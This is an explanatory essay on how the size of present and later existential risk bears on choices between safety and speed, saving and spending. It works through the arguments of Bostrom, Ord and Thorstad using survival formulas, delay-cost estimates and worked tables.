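# How the size of present existential risk changes the best use of resources over time

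## The question and the quantities it needs

Existential risk is the probability that, within a stated period, humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of what it could have achieved. Philosophers have written about it since at least the 1980s, and economists later built it into models of growth, saving and technology. Much of this literature is about how large the risk is and what would reduce it. Some of it is about whether a society should use its money, labour and raw materials differently now than later if the risk is high now and will be low later.

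Suppose two planners have the same population, technology and savings, and both want civilisation to do as well as possible over its whole history. They have equally good evidence about the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, but the first believes it is one in six and the second believes it is one in ten million. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the one-in-six estimate for the next hundred years in a University of Oxford interview, *We're all playing Russian roulette*. If a new technology is dangerous and ten more years of testing would make it somewhat safer, the first planner has a strong case for waiting and the second has hardly any. It is harder to say whether the first planner should also save less, or whether a safety budget should be spent this year or invested, because the answers depend on what happens to the risk after this century. In the distant future, it may well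 fall to the level the second planner faces.

### Catastrophe, hazard rate and survival

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) points out that extinction alone is a poor test. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, so the loss lies in dying out early, and replacement by another species with comparable minds need not be a loss. Extinction also leaves out cases that are about as bad, such as a war or pandemic after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a permanent worldwide tyranny, or a change of climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", covers all of these cases and is reproduced in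 Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*.

People cannot observe whether a catastrophe is permanent when it happens. Greaves notes, for example, that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it would last. But planning requires only a probability that it will. A cruder simplification in the arithmetic is to treat every existential catastrophe as a total loss, so that a permanent loss of 70% of humanity's prospects counts as a loss of 100%. This error is less than a factor of two, while the comparisons at issue depend on factors of a million.

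A probability per century is too coarse for choices about timing. The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given survival so far. In an economic model of technology and survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, draw the hazard rate as a curve over time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk. Write *X*(*t*) for the area up to year *t*. The probability that civilisation survives to year *t* is then

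*S*(*t*) = e^(−*X*(*t*)).

The exponential arises because the yearly chances of survival multiply. Civilisation survives any one year with probability 1 − *h*, and it has to survive every year up to *t* to reach year *t*. When *h* is small, 1 − *h* is almost exactly e^(−*h*), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Cumulative risk is therefore a sum of yearly hazards, not a probability, and it can exceed 1. A cumulative risk of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival, and a cumulative risk of 3 leaves 5%. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) suggested minimising this same quantity ("the integral of existential risk") as a rule of thumb for anyone concerned with the very long run, but warned that the rule would sometimes give the wrong answer.

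The same formula converts a century's risk into a yearly one. If *r* is the risk for this century and the yearly hazard rate *h* is constant within it, then *r* = 1 − e^(−100*h*), and so *h* = −ln(1 − *r*)/100. For *r* = 1/6 this gives 0.00182, or about 0.18% a year. Dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.167%, which is a little too low because the hazard applies only in years that civilisation reaches. The second planner's risk of one in ten million per century converts to one in a billion per year, and the correction is negligible. The first planner's hazard rate is about 1.8 million times the second's.

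If each rate stayed at its present level, the first civilisation would last about 550 years on average, with a 16% chance of reaching a thousand years and roughly one chance in 80 million of reaching ten thousand. The second would last a billion years on average, and its total risk over the first ten thousand years would be one in 100,000.

Even the second civilisation is eventually doomed if its hazard rate never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk over all future time is finite. A constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity, and so does a hazard that falls towards zero too slowly. Suppose the first planner's 0.18% falls to half its starting value after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on. Cumulative risk then grows without limit, and the chance of survival falls to about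 19% at a million years and 5% at a billion. If the hazard instead falls to a quarter after 100 years, a ninth after 200, a sixteenth after 300 and so on, cumulative risk over all future time is only 0.18, and the chance of surviving for ever is about five in six.

Surviving "for ever" is an idealisation. Stars burn out, so a civilisation that could use its surroundings for some billions of years needs only a small cumulative risk over those years. Natural hazards also limit the idealisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model only catastrophes that humanity might cause, and cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes contribute an extinction risk of less than one in 870,000 per year. The second planner's total risk is about a thousand times lower than that upper bound, so either the true natural rate is far below the bound or the second planner's civilisation has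 learned to deal with asteroids and supervolcanoes too.

### A dangerous period that ends

If the first planner's figure is right, the survival formula implies that a long future requires the hazard rate to fall soon. A time of perils is a limited period of high existential risk followed by a long period of very low risk. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving the high-risk period is 58% if it lasts three centuries and 16% if it lasts ten.

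The idea predates the mathematics. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, finds it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The name "the time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1994 imagined a progression that might be common to many planets. Intelligent life discovers science, which gives it unprecedented power to save and to destroy. Some civilisations then set limits on what they may do and survive this period, while others perish. In 2011 Parfit called the present the hinge of history and suggested that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, after which its descendants could spread through the galaxy. Bostrom's 2014 talk compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot stay as it is, although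 it was stable on the launch pad and would be stable again in space.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) develops the view at book length. Ord argues that the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom is widening, and that this situation is unsustainable. He expects that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term potential.

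These writers describe different ways to escape the period of high risk. In Sagan's account, the survivors restrain themselves. Parfit, in a 2015 talk, emphasised settling other worlds, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. Ord wants a society that will never again pose such risks to itself. These differences affect how low the later risk would go and how long it would stay there, because restraint might not last, and settling other worlds doesn't protect against disasters that can spread between them. The early statements also offered little argument. MacAskill observes that Parfit simply asserted the claim in print, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that most later writers have done little more.

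MacAskill adds two conditions. High risk now makes the present special only if risk will be lower later. It might instead be even higher at some later date, or stay high indefinitely, in which case there is no long future to protect. Somebody must also be able to reduce the risk, because otherwise it gives a planner no reason to spend differently.

### Two risks and four choices

The risk this century, *r*, is separate from the risk per century after the dangerous period, *q*. People who say that existential risk is high often don't make clear which they mean, and the two have different practical consequences. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows this with a model in which every century carries the same risk and has the same value. In that model, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Raising *r* gives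 safety work more danger to remove, but raising *q* along with it shortens the future that the work protects, and the two effects cancel. If *r* is high but *q* is very low, the effects no longer cancel, and safety work during the dangerous period can be enormously valuable.

Risk bears on at least four choices about resources.

1. Safety or speed. A society can bring advanced technology forward, or hold it back for the sake of making it less dangerous.
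2. Using resources or saving them. It can draw down its capital and its raw materials quickly, or leave more of them for later.
3. Early or late safety spending. A foundation with a fund for reducing existential risk can spend it this year, or invest it and spend a larger sum in fifty years.
4. Safety or consumption. Out of each year's income, a society can give up more or less of what it would otherwise enjoy in order to lower the hazard rate.

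The two risks can favour opposite actions in the same choice. In the second choice, a high *r* is a reason to use resources now, since there may be nobody left to use what the present generation saves, but a low *q* is a reason to save, since anyone who survives will have a very long time to use the savings. In the third choice, a high *r* favours early spending if money spent today can actually reduce risk. MacAskill, who doubts that the present is the best time to act, thinks that people with an impartial concern for the long run should generally invest.

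On the first choice, a high *r* does not necessarily favour slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if danger builds up with the time a civilisation spends at a risky stage of technology, passing through that stage faster can lower cumulative risk. On the fourth choice, they expect a richer society to give up more consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, and their lives and their future are worth more to them. On that account, a low *q* is partly the result of earlier choices, and a planner who treats it as fixed overlooks their effect.

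### The comparison of orders of magnitude

Comparing a delay with an existential risk also requires the delay cost, *w*, which is the share of the long-run stock lost for each year that its use is postponed. The long-run stock is all the matter and energy that a surviving civilisation could use over the rest of its history. It is vast but, as Bostrom points out in the 2014 talk, apparently finite, because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a certain distance out of reach. It also shrinks while nobody uses it, because stars radiate energy that nobody captures.

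The central argument compares the yearly loss from delay with the yearly loss from existential risk. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) compares delay with extinction in a way that implies each year of delay loses about a billionth of the long-run stock. At a risk of one in six per century, the expected loss each year is about 0.18% of the stock, roughly a million times as much. A planner who faces that risk should therefore accept a very long delay in return for a small gain in safety. At a risk of one in ten million per century, the two yearly losses are about equal, so delay deserves as much attention as risk.

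The argument gives distant benefits their full weight, but many economic models apply pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. In a calculation, pure time preference works just like a hazard rate. At a rate of ρ per year, a benefit in year *t* counts for e^(−(ρ*t* + *X*(*t*))) of what it would count for today, and the first planner's hazard discounts the future exactly as a ρ of 0.18% would. But a hazard rate is a fact about the world, which a society may be able to change and which may fall by itself, while pure time preference is an attitude that persists however safe the world becomes. A pure time preference of 1% a year reduces a benefit a thousand years away to about one part in twenty thousand, before any allowance for risk, and nearly all of the long-run stock lies much further off than that. Bostrom assumes no such discounting, though he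 holds that his conclusion would survive some degree of it. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model will devote some resources to safety at any discount rate, because a catastrophe would also take away the next few decades.

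## A year of delay compared with a year of risk

The figure of a billionth a year follows from Bostrom's seven-page paper *Astronomical Waste*, whose first few pages seem to argue for haste.

### The case for haste and its reversal

Bostrom begins with the starlight that goes to waste, which a sufficiently advanced civilisation could have used to support people with good lives. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, assuming it has about 10^13 stars. With forms of nanotechnology that engineers have already outlined, one star might power 10^42 computing operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. If a detailed enough simulation of a brain would have experiences like a person's, the supercluster could support 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 people at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century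 of delay loses 10^38 lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29 a second.

For readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences, Bostrom offers an estimate based on biological humans, with ten billion to a star. Each second of delay then loses over 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the population of the Earth. Bostrom sets aside the astronomer Milan Ćirković's far larger estimate of 10^46 lives a century because it assumes that a civilisation could put all of the lost energy to productive use, and no known technology comes close to that.

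Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On this view, these numbers appear to make speed more important than almost anything else. A discovery that brought settlement of the supercluster forward by one second would add 10^29 lives, and few charitable causes could do as much good. A non-utilitarian who values friendship, knowledge or noble character as well as happiness will reach the same conclusion, provided that these goods add up across people and count equally whenever they occur.

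This reasoning leaves out the chance that settlement never happens. An existential catastrophe would permanently forfeit the same stream of lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if the stream of 10^38 lives a century ran for one billion years, or ten million centuries, it would contain 10^45 lives. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 10^43 of them in expectation. A year's delay loses 10^36, so the reduction in risk is worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay. Bostrom gives the answer as "over 10 million years". It doesn't depend on how many stars there are or on whether computers can have experiences, because the number of lives per century multiplies both losses and cancels. With biological humans, for example, both losses are 10^15 times smaller.

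The delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Bostrom therefore concludes that a utilitarian should try to maximise the probability that settlement eventually happens, since even a slight change in that probability outweighs any likely change in the date. (If only the people alive now matter, a possibility that Bostrom treats separately, speed regains much of its importance.)

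### Where the delay cost comes from

The comparison depends on the delay cost, *w*, and "billions of years" is a loose basis for it. Cosmology allows a better estimate.

Most of the loss comes from the accelerating expansion of space. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how many galaxies are still within reach. A signal that left the Earth today at the speed of light could eventually get to any galaxy that now lies within 16.5 billion light years, and to none beyond that distance. A signal that left next year would have a radius one light year shorter, measured by where the galaxies are today. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

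*w* ≈ 3 × 1/(16.5 billion) = 1/(5.5 billion) ≈ 2 × 10^(−10) per year.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, the figure that also appears in *The Precipice*. The absolute loss is enormous. About three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach become unreachable each year, which amounts to thousands of stars every second. But the proportion lost is very small and stays small for a long time. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years loses about 2%. The loss becomes serious only at around a billion years, when it reaches 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

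Slower travel hardly changes these proportions. A civilisation limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but that amount would shrink by the same fraction with each year of delay.

Stars also use up fuel while nobody collects their light. The Sun will shine for about ten billion years in total, so a year of uncollected sunlight is roughly one ten-billionth of its lifetime output. The fraction is even smaller for the smallest stars, which will burn for trillions of years. These fractions may still overstate the loss, because a civilisation might be able to get far more energy from matter than stars release. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole converts 5.7% of its mass into light on the way in.

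In a blog post, Paul Christiano (2013) made a more general argument that needs almost no cosmology. He put the loss at no more than about one part in ten billion a year, because the universe is at least ten billion years old. If some process had been destroying 1% of all usable resources every million years, practically nothing would be left after ten billion years, yet most of the universe's matter and energy is still there. An encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, adds that the observed expansion and burning down of the universe seem slow enough to fit the bound.

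Christiano's bound is better treated as a reason to expect a low rate than as a strict limit, because processes can start late or speed up. By Ord's account, the expansion of space was slowing until about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang and has been accelerating since. Ord's estimate of *w* is about twice the supposed maximum. Still, two very different methods agree to within a factor of two or three, which is close enough when the competing quantity is a million or more times larger.

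Ord's calculation assumes the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord warns that this isn't settled, so the age of the universe is also a useful check. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no limit to the number of reachable galaxies, and this part of the loss from delay would shrink. If dark energy instead grew stronger, it could tear apart galaxies and eventually atoms, and a civilisation would have less time than Ord calculates. Current measurements are consistent with the standard model but do not exclude either alternative.

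### How long a delay is worth

Let *p* be the probability of surviving the dangerous period if development goes ahead at once, and suppose that a delay of *T* years would raise it to *p* + *d*. Write *V* for the value of the whole long-run stock. Without the delay, the expected value of the future is *pV*. With the delay, survival is more likely but a share *wT* of the stock has gone, so the expected value is (*p* + *d*)(1 − *wT*)*V*. The delay pays when

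(*p* + *d*)(1 − *wT*) > *p*.

*V* has cancelled, as the number of lives did in Bostrom's version. Rearranging gives *T* < *d*/((*p* + *d*)*w*), and when *d* is small compared with *p* this is very nearly

*T* < *d*/(*pw*).

For a gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival, with *p* near 1 and *w* = 2 × 10^(−10), the break-even delay is 50 million years. The break-even delay is longer if survival is less likely to begin with, because the same percentage point is a larger proportional gain. With a one-in-six risk, *p* = 5/6 and the break-even delay is about 60 million years.

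Bostrom's figure is lower because he counts a different loss. The Virgo Supercluster is close enough that cosmic expansion will not carry it out of reach for tens of billions of years, so starting a year late loses no galaxies there, only one year of using them out of however many years they last. If they last one billion years, *w* is 10^(−9), or five times Ord's figure, and the break-even delay for one percentage point is ten million years. If they last ten billion, *w* is half of Ord's figure and the delay is 100 million years. Bostrom's estimate of "over" ten million years covers both cases.

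Counting lost years may also overstate the harm of delay, because a civilisation might be able to make up for them later. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a piece of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling, so a civilisation that gathered its matter early might be able to do far more computation with it by waiting. Ord mentions this possibility and notes that other physicists have questioned it. If it is right, the urgent task is to reach the galaxies before they recede out of reach, and a delay in using them afterwards would do little harm or might even help.

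The most important assumption behind a small *w* is that the future could be very long. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents humanity's future as a curve of the value it produces each year, with the area under the curve as the total. Moving the curve one year earlier, while the final date stays fixed, removes a year at the present level and adds one at the final level. Raising the chance of survival multiplies the entire area. If humanity spends most of its history near a high plateau, the proportional gain from an advance is its length divided by the length of the future, which can be compared with the proportional gain in survival. In this model *w* is one divided by humanity's lifespan in years. For a species that lasts a million years, which Ord takes as typical, *w* is one in a million.

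The table gives the break-even delay for several gains in survival under the three values of *w*, with *p* near 1.

| Gain in survival probability (*d*) | *w* = 2 × 10^(−10) (Ord, receding galaxies) | *w* = 10^(−9) (Bostrom, a billion years of use) | *w* = 10^(−6) (a future of a million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 50 million years | 10 million years | 10,000 years |
| 0.1 percentage points | 5 million years | 1 million years | 1,000 years |
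| One in a million | 5,000 years | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| One in a billion | 5 years | 1 year | 9 hours |

Even in the last column, a year's delay needs to raise the chance of survival by only one in a million to be worthwhile. Ord considers that much easier than advancing all of civilisation by a year, which might take roughly all of humanity's effort for a year. The case for speed would be stronger if the value produced each year rose to a very high, narrow peak, so that reaching it a year sooner was worth far more than an average year.

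Improvements other than a better chance of survival could also make up for a year's delay. Ord points out that an improvement of one part in five billion in what civilisation accomplishes in each galaxy would be enough. An improvement a third as large in the speed of its spacecraft would also be enough, since the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford, concluded more broadly from Bostrom's argument that effects on the distant future outweigh short-term ones, and that reducing existential risk is one such effect among several. If people today can change humanity's course in other lasting ways, for instance by improving the quality of future lives, those changes belong in the comparison too. In Ord's framework, a 1% improvement in every future year is worth as much as a 1% proportional gain in the chance of survival.

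### The gap between *h* and *w*

If existential risk this century is one in six, a hazard rate of 0.18% a year, then one year of risk loses as much expected value as about nine million years of delay, using Ord's estimate of the loss from delay. Even if the future lasted only a million years, the expected loss from a year of risk would be three orders of magnitude larger than the loss from a year of delay.

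Risk outweighs delay even if one in six is far too high an estimate. The EA Forum entry assumes a risk of only 0.1% over the next decade, or about 1% a century. The expected loss from that risk is a thousandth of all attainable value, a million times the loss from ten years' delay, which is perhaps a billionth.

But a planner deciding whether to wait needs to know how much waiting would change the risk. An extra year of delay is worthwhile if it raises the probability of survival by more than *pw*, which is about *w* when survival is likely. Speed takes priority over safety only when the risk that a year's delay could remove falls below that level. At a hazard of 0.18% a year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes even one part in nine million of the hazard. At a hazard of one in a billion a year, it has to remove a fifth. Once the total risk is below about one in 50 million per century,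 the gain in safety cannot justify a year's delay, even if the delay removes all of that year's risk.

The best delay is usually much shorter than the break-even delay, because each extra year of waiting tends to reduce risk by less than the year before. Suppose that a new technology carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe when society adopts it, and that each year of research beforehand cuts the remaining risk by 2%. The first year of research removes 0.2 percentage points and the hundredth removes less than 0.03. With *w* at 2 × 10^(−10), further delay is worthwhile for about 800 years, after which too little risk remains to justify it. A planner who waited until the break-even limit would wait hundreds of millions of years and end up no better off than by going ahead immediately. One percentage point of safety could justify a delay of at most fifty million years, but obtaining it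 doesn't require waiting that long.

### Whether waiting removes the risk

The research example assumes that time makes the technology safer. If a delay postpones everything equally, it only postpones the catastrophe. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a technology so destructive that its discovery leads to extinction soon afterwards. Delaying all progress by a year then gives humanity one more year at its present quality of life, followed by the same history and the same end. That extra year has some value, but the long-run stock does not depend on it. Even if the hazard rate in such a world were high every year, a general slowdown would not raise the probability of reaching the stars. A delay can save the long-run stock only if people use the time to change what happens, by testing the technology, building institutions to control it, or developing defences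 first.

Part of the hazard may also come from catastrophes after which the long-run stock would still be used. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises this objection about artificial intelligence. If AI systems replaced humanity, it would be a complete disaster for everyone now alive, but Earth-originating intelligence might still spread across the universe. The essay calls this a catastrophe of replacement and denies that it is astronomical in Bostrom's sense. The objection fails if the machines would fill the galaxies without producing anything of value, because that would waste the stock as thoroughly as extinction. But if their lives or achievements were worth as much as those of human descendants, that part of the risk would have to be subtracted from *h* before comparing *h* with *w*.

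Postponing a technology can also increase risk, because society remains exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Some of these are state risks, which accumulate with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Suppose the society in the research example also faces a separate hazard of 0.01% a year, perhaps from nuclear war, which the new technology would end. The best delay falls from 800 years to about 150. If the separate hazard is 0.1% a year, the best delay falls to less than 40 years, and above about 0.22% a year the society should not wait at all. In all these cases, the other hazard limits the delay, and the loss of galaxies has practically no effect on its length.

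The annual risk of extinction from natural hazards alone could exceed *w*. The upper bound on that risk, one in 870,000, is nearly 6,000 times *w*, and a true rate a thousand times lower would still be greater than *w*. If settling other worlds would protect civilisation from asteroids and supervolcanoes, the danger of staying on one planet is a stronger reason for haste than the starlight going to waste. Ćirković argues in *Forecast for the Next Eon* that civilisations that do not spread out are more prone to existential risks of every kind, so an estimate of the resources lost by settling later understates the harm of waiting.

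The sign of the effect therefore matters much more than *w*, and modellers often assume it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, values a one-year pause in science by assuming that civilisation faces no risk of a fatal event during the paused year. Ord considers the reverse assumption, that moving progress forward skips the risk of the period it leaves out, and finds that speed can then be worthwhile even if all the later dangers arrive sooner. Bostrom's argument favours neither assumption. It implies that a planner should choose the pace with the higher probability of eventual success, and decide by the loss from delay only when the two probabilities differ by less than a few parts in ten billion for each year of delay.

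## Why lower risk later makes survival now worth more

The break-even delays in the last section are based on the assumption that a civilisation that survives the dangerous period gets the whole long-run stock. That would be wrong if survivors faced the same danger in every later century. The value of a gain in safety depends on how long survivors can expect to last, and therefore on the later risk, *q*.

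### Constant risk

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, set out a simple model of this dependence. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, gave a fuller account of it, which Thorstad cites under the name Adamczewski, and Thorstad then built an argument on it. The model assumes that each century civilisation survives has the same value *v*, that each carries the same risk *r*, and that nothing after a catastrophe has any value. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

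*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risk alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century's value, *v*, and a future from next century onwards worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The action is therefore worth

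*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

As the first section noted, the level of risk cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether that risk is high or low. Sittler quotes Ord's comment that there is "no sweet spot" between the two. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, because civilisation then faces the same risk from the next century on.

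These amounts are modest. In Thorstad's example, an action cuts this century's risk by a trillionth. In the model, this is worth a trillionth of a century of human existence, or about ten months of one person's life with eight billion people alive. Lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

The cancellation depends on measuring the cut as a proportion of the existing risk. Ord measures it this way because each percentage point becomes harder to remove as fewer remain. If an action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, *d*, it is worth *dv*/*r*, which is lower when risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

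If risk is constant, a year of delay is also as bad as a year of risk. At a constant hazard rate *h*, civilisation lasts 1/*h* years on average, so a year of delay loses a share *h* of its expected future, the same share as a year of risk. The factor of a million in the last section arises only if the hazard rate falls.

### Risk that falls after this century

Now keep the risk at *r* this century and let it be *q* in every later one. The same action still adds *fr* to the chance of survival, but survival now secures *v* + *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*, or *v*/*q*. The action is worth

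*frv*/*q*.

Suppose the risk this century is 20% and an action cuts it by a tenth, to 18%. If the risk in each later century is also 20%, the action is worth 0.1*v*, as before. It is worth 2*v* if later risk is 1%, 200*v* if it is 0.01%, and 20,000*v* if it is one in a million. Each tenfold fall in later risk multiplies the gain by ten because it makes the survivors' expected future ten times as long. If the risk were the first planner's one in six this century and the second planner's one in ten million afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 170,000 centuries. With a risk of 20% now and one in a million later, even Thorstad's cut of a trillionth would be worth some 160,000 years of life.

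Higher present risk makes a proportional cut in that risk more valuable, but it does not change the value of a cut of a fixed size. If later risk is one in a million, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth 10,000*v* whether the present risk is 20% or 2%. A high *r* therefore strengthens the case for safety work only if larger or easier reductions are available in a dangerous century. That is plausible, since the easiest measures have probably not all been taken, but it does not follow from the model.

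### A dangerous period of many centuries

The calculation so far ends the danger after one century. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* lets it last for *N* centuries, each with risk *r*. An action that cuts only this century's risk is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The left-hand part is the gain during the dangerous period, and this gain is always less than the value of one century. The rest is the gain in the safe period. Civilisation reaches the safe period only if it survives another *N* − 1 dangerous centuries, so this gain is multiplied by (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1). At a risk of 20% per century, that factor is about 0.13 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and 0.00002 if it lasts fifty.

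The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century (*q*) | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 20,000 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. If the first person can expect a long life after the weekend, they should spend heavily on surviving it. The second person will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to spend the money enjoying the time they have left.

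If the dangerous period is long, a higher risk per century can make it less valuable to cut this century's risk by a given proportion. The long-run gain from the cut is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), where *r* is the risk per century and *N* is the number of dangerous centuries. This gain is greatest when *r* = 1/*N*. If the period lasts ten centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth more when the risk is 10% per century than when it is 20%, because the higher risk also makes humanity less likely to survive the next nine centuries.

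Thorstad argues against the belief that the best ways of reducing existential risk are astronomically valuable, far more so than causes such as fighting poverty. On the simple model, a high risk this century doesn't support this belief, though many people who hold it put the risk near 20% and take that figure as support. The two views are easy to reconcile only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this to be likely. Campaigners who argue that risk is high without saying why it will fall may therefore weaken the case that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

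### Risk in one century and risk over all of them

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that some well-known calculations leave out later risk. In one of them, Bostrom (2013) imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by one part in a hundred million would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

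Thorstad replies that this is a reduction in the risk over the whole billion years, and people today can affect only the risk in this century and perhaps a few more. A billion years is ten million centuries. For even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving them all at a constant risk, civilisation would have to hold that risk to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is roughly a hundred-thousandth of 20%. The "small" reduction in total risk could require an enormous reduction in every century's risk, and people not yet born would have to make most of it.

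Sittler makes a related criticism of what Ord called the trivial model, which values the future at (1 − *R*)*A*, where *A* is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and *R* is the entire risk of failing to. The model assigns no value to a future in which humanity lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out, and people can easily substitute this century's risk for *R*. The break-even delays were calculated this way, with *p* for 1 − *R*.

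But the substitution is legitimate if later risk is low enough. Suppose *q*, the risk in each later century, is far below one in ten million, so that humanity will very probably last the full billion years if it survives this century. An action that adds one part in a hundred million to the chance of surviving this century then adds nearly as much to the chance of surviving all ten million centuries, and Bostrom's arithmetic is right. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false but calls it misleading. It seems fairer to say that the claim rests on an unstated assumption, though a very large one.

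Thorstad also accuses modellers of ignoring background risk, meaning the other dangers that remain after a programme has reduced one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three estimates of the biological risk, between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century, gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But if the total risk from all causes is 20% in every century, another catastrophe would probably prevent most of those future years of life. Thorstad finds that the cost then rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the programme cuts biological risk in every century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if it does so only in this one. For comparison, the best global health charities spend about $100 per year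 of life saved.

Nearly all of that increase comes from danger in later centuries. If the other risks were 20% this century and negligible afterwards, a programme confined to this century would save about four-fifths as many years of life as the original estimate implies, so the $50 figure would rise to about $63.

### Growth, lasting reductions and later generations

The model holds the value of a century constant, but later centuries may contain more people with better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and we cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the *n*th century is worth *n* times the present one, the cut is worth 0.5*v*. If it is worth *n*² times as much, the cut is worth 4.5*v*. With *n*³, which is roughly how a sphere of settlements grows when it spreads at a steady speed, the cut is worth about 60*v*. At a constant risk of 0.2%,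 the three figures are 50*v*, about 50,000*v* and 75 million *v*. Growth raises the value of survival at every level of risk, but much more when risk is low, because more of the value then lies in distant centuries.

This limit may not hold if value grows exponentially. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the sum would be infinite if value grew by 25% or more each century for ever. Thorstad thinks such growth is implausible, because income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Sittler notes that physics also rules out endless exponential growth in population, and allows cubic growth at best in the long run.

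A single large jump in the value of each century is harder to dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill, in estimates that Thorstad reproduces, suppose that the Earth could support 10^10 lives a century and the solar system 10^19. If civilisation reached the larger number after ten centuries, each century from then on would be worth a billion times as much as one at the smaller number. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about ten million present centuries, even if risk stayed at 20% for ever. So astronomical values can come from an early and enormous rise in the value of each century, as well as from very low later risk.

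Thorstad answers that these figures describe how many people a place could hold, while the calculation should use the number likely to live there. He counts this as the third mistake in his paper. Fertility is falling almost everywhere, and a projection by the economists Geruso and Spears, which assumes that it settles at 1.66 births per woman, gives only twenty to thirty billion future people. Space settlement might also be slow. In a model by the philosopher Tarsney, settlers spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, starting a thousand years from now. A million dollars spent on safety then does more good than the same sum spent on global health if risk stays below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changes the model so that each colony takes a thousand years to mature before sending ships to the next star, and the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

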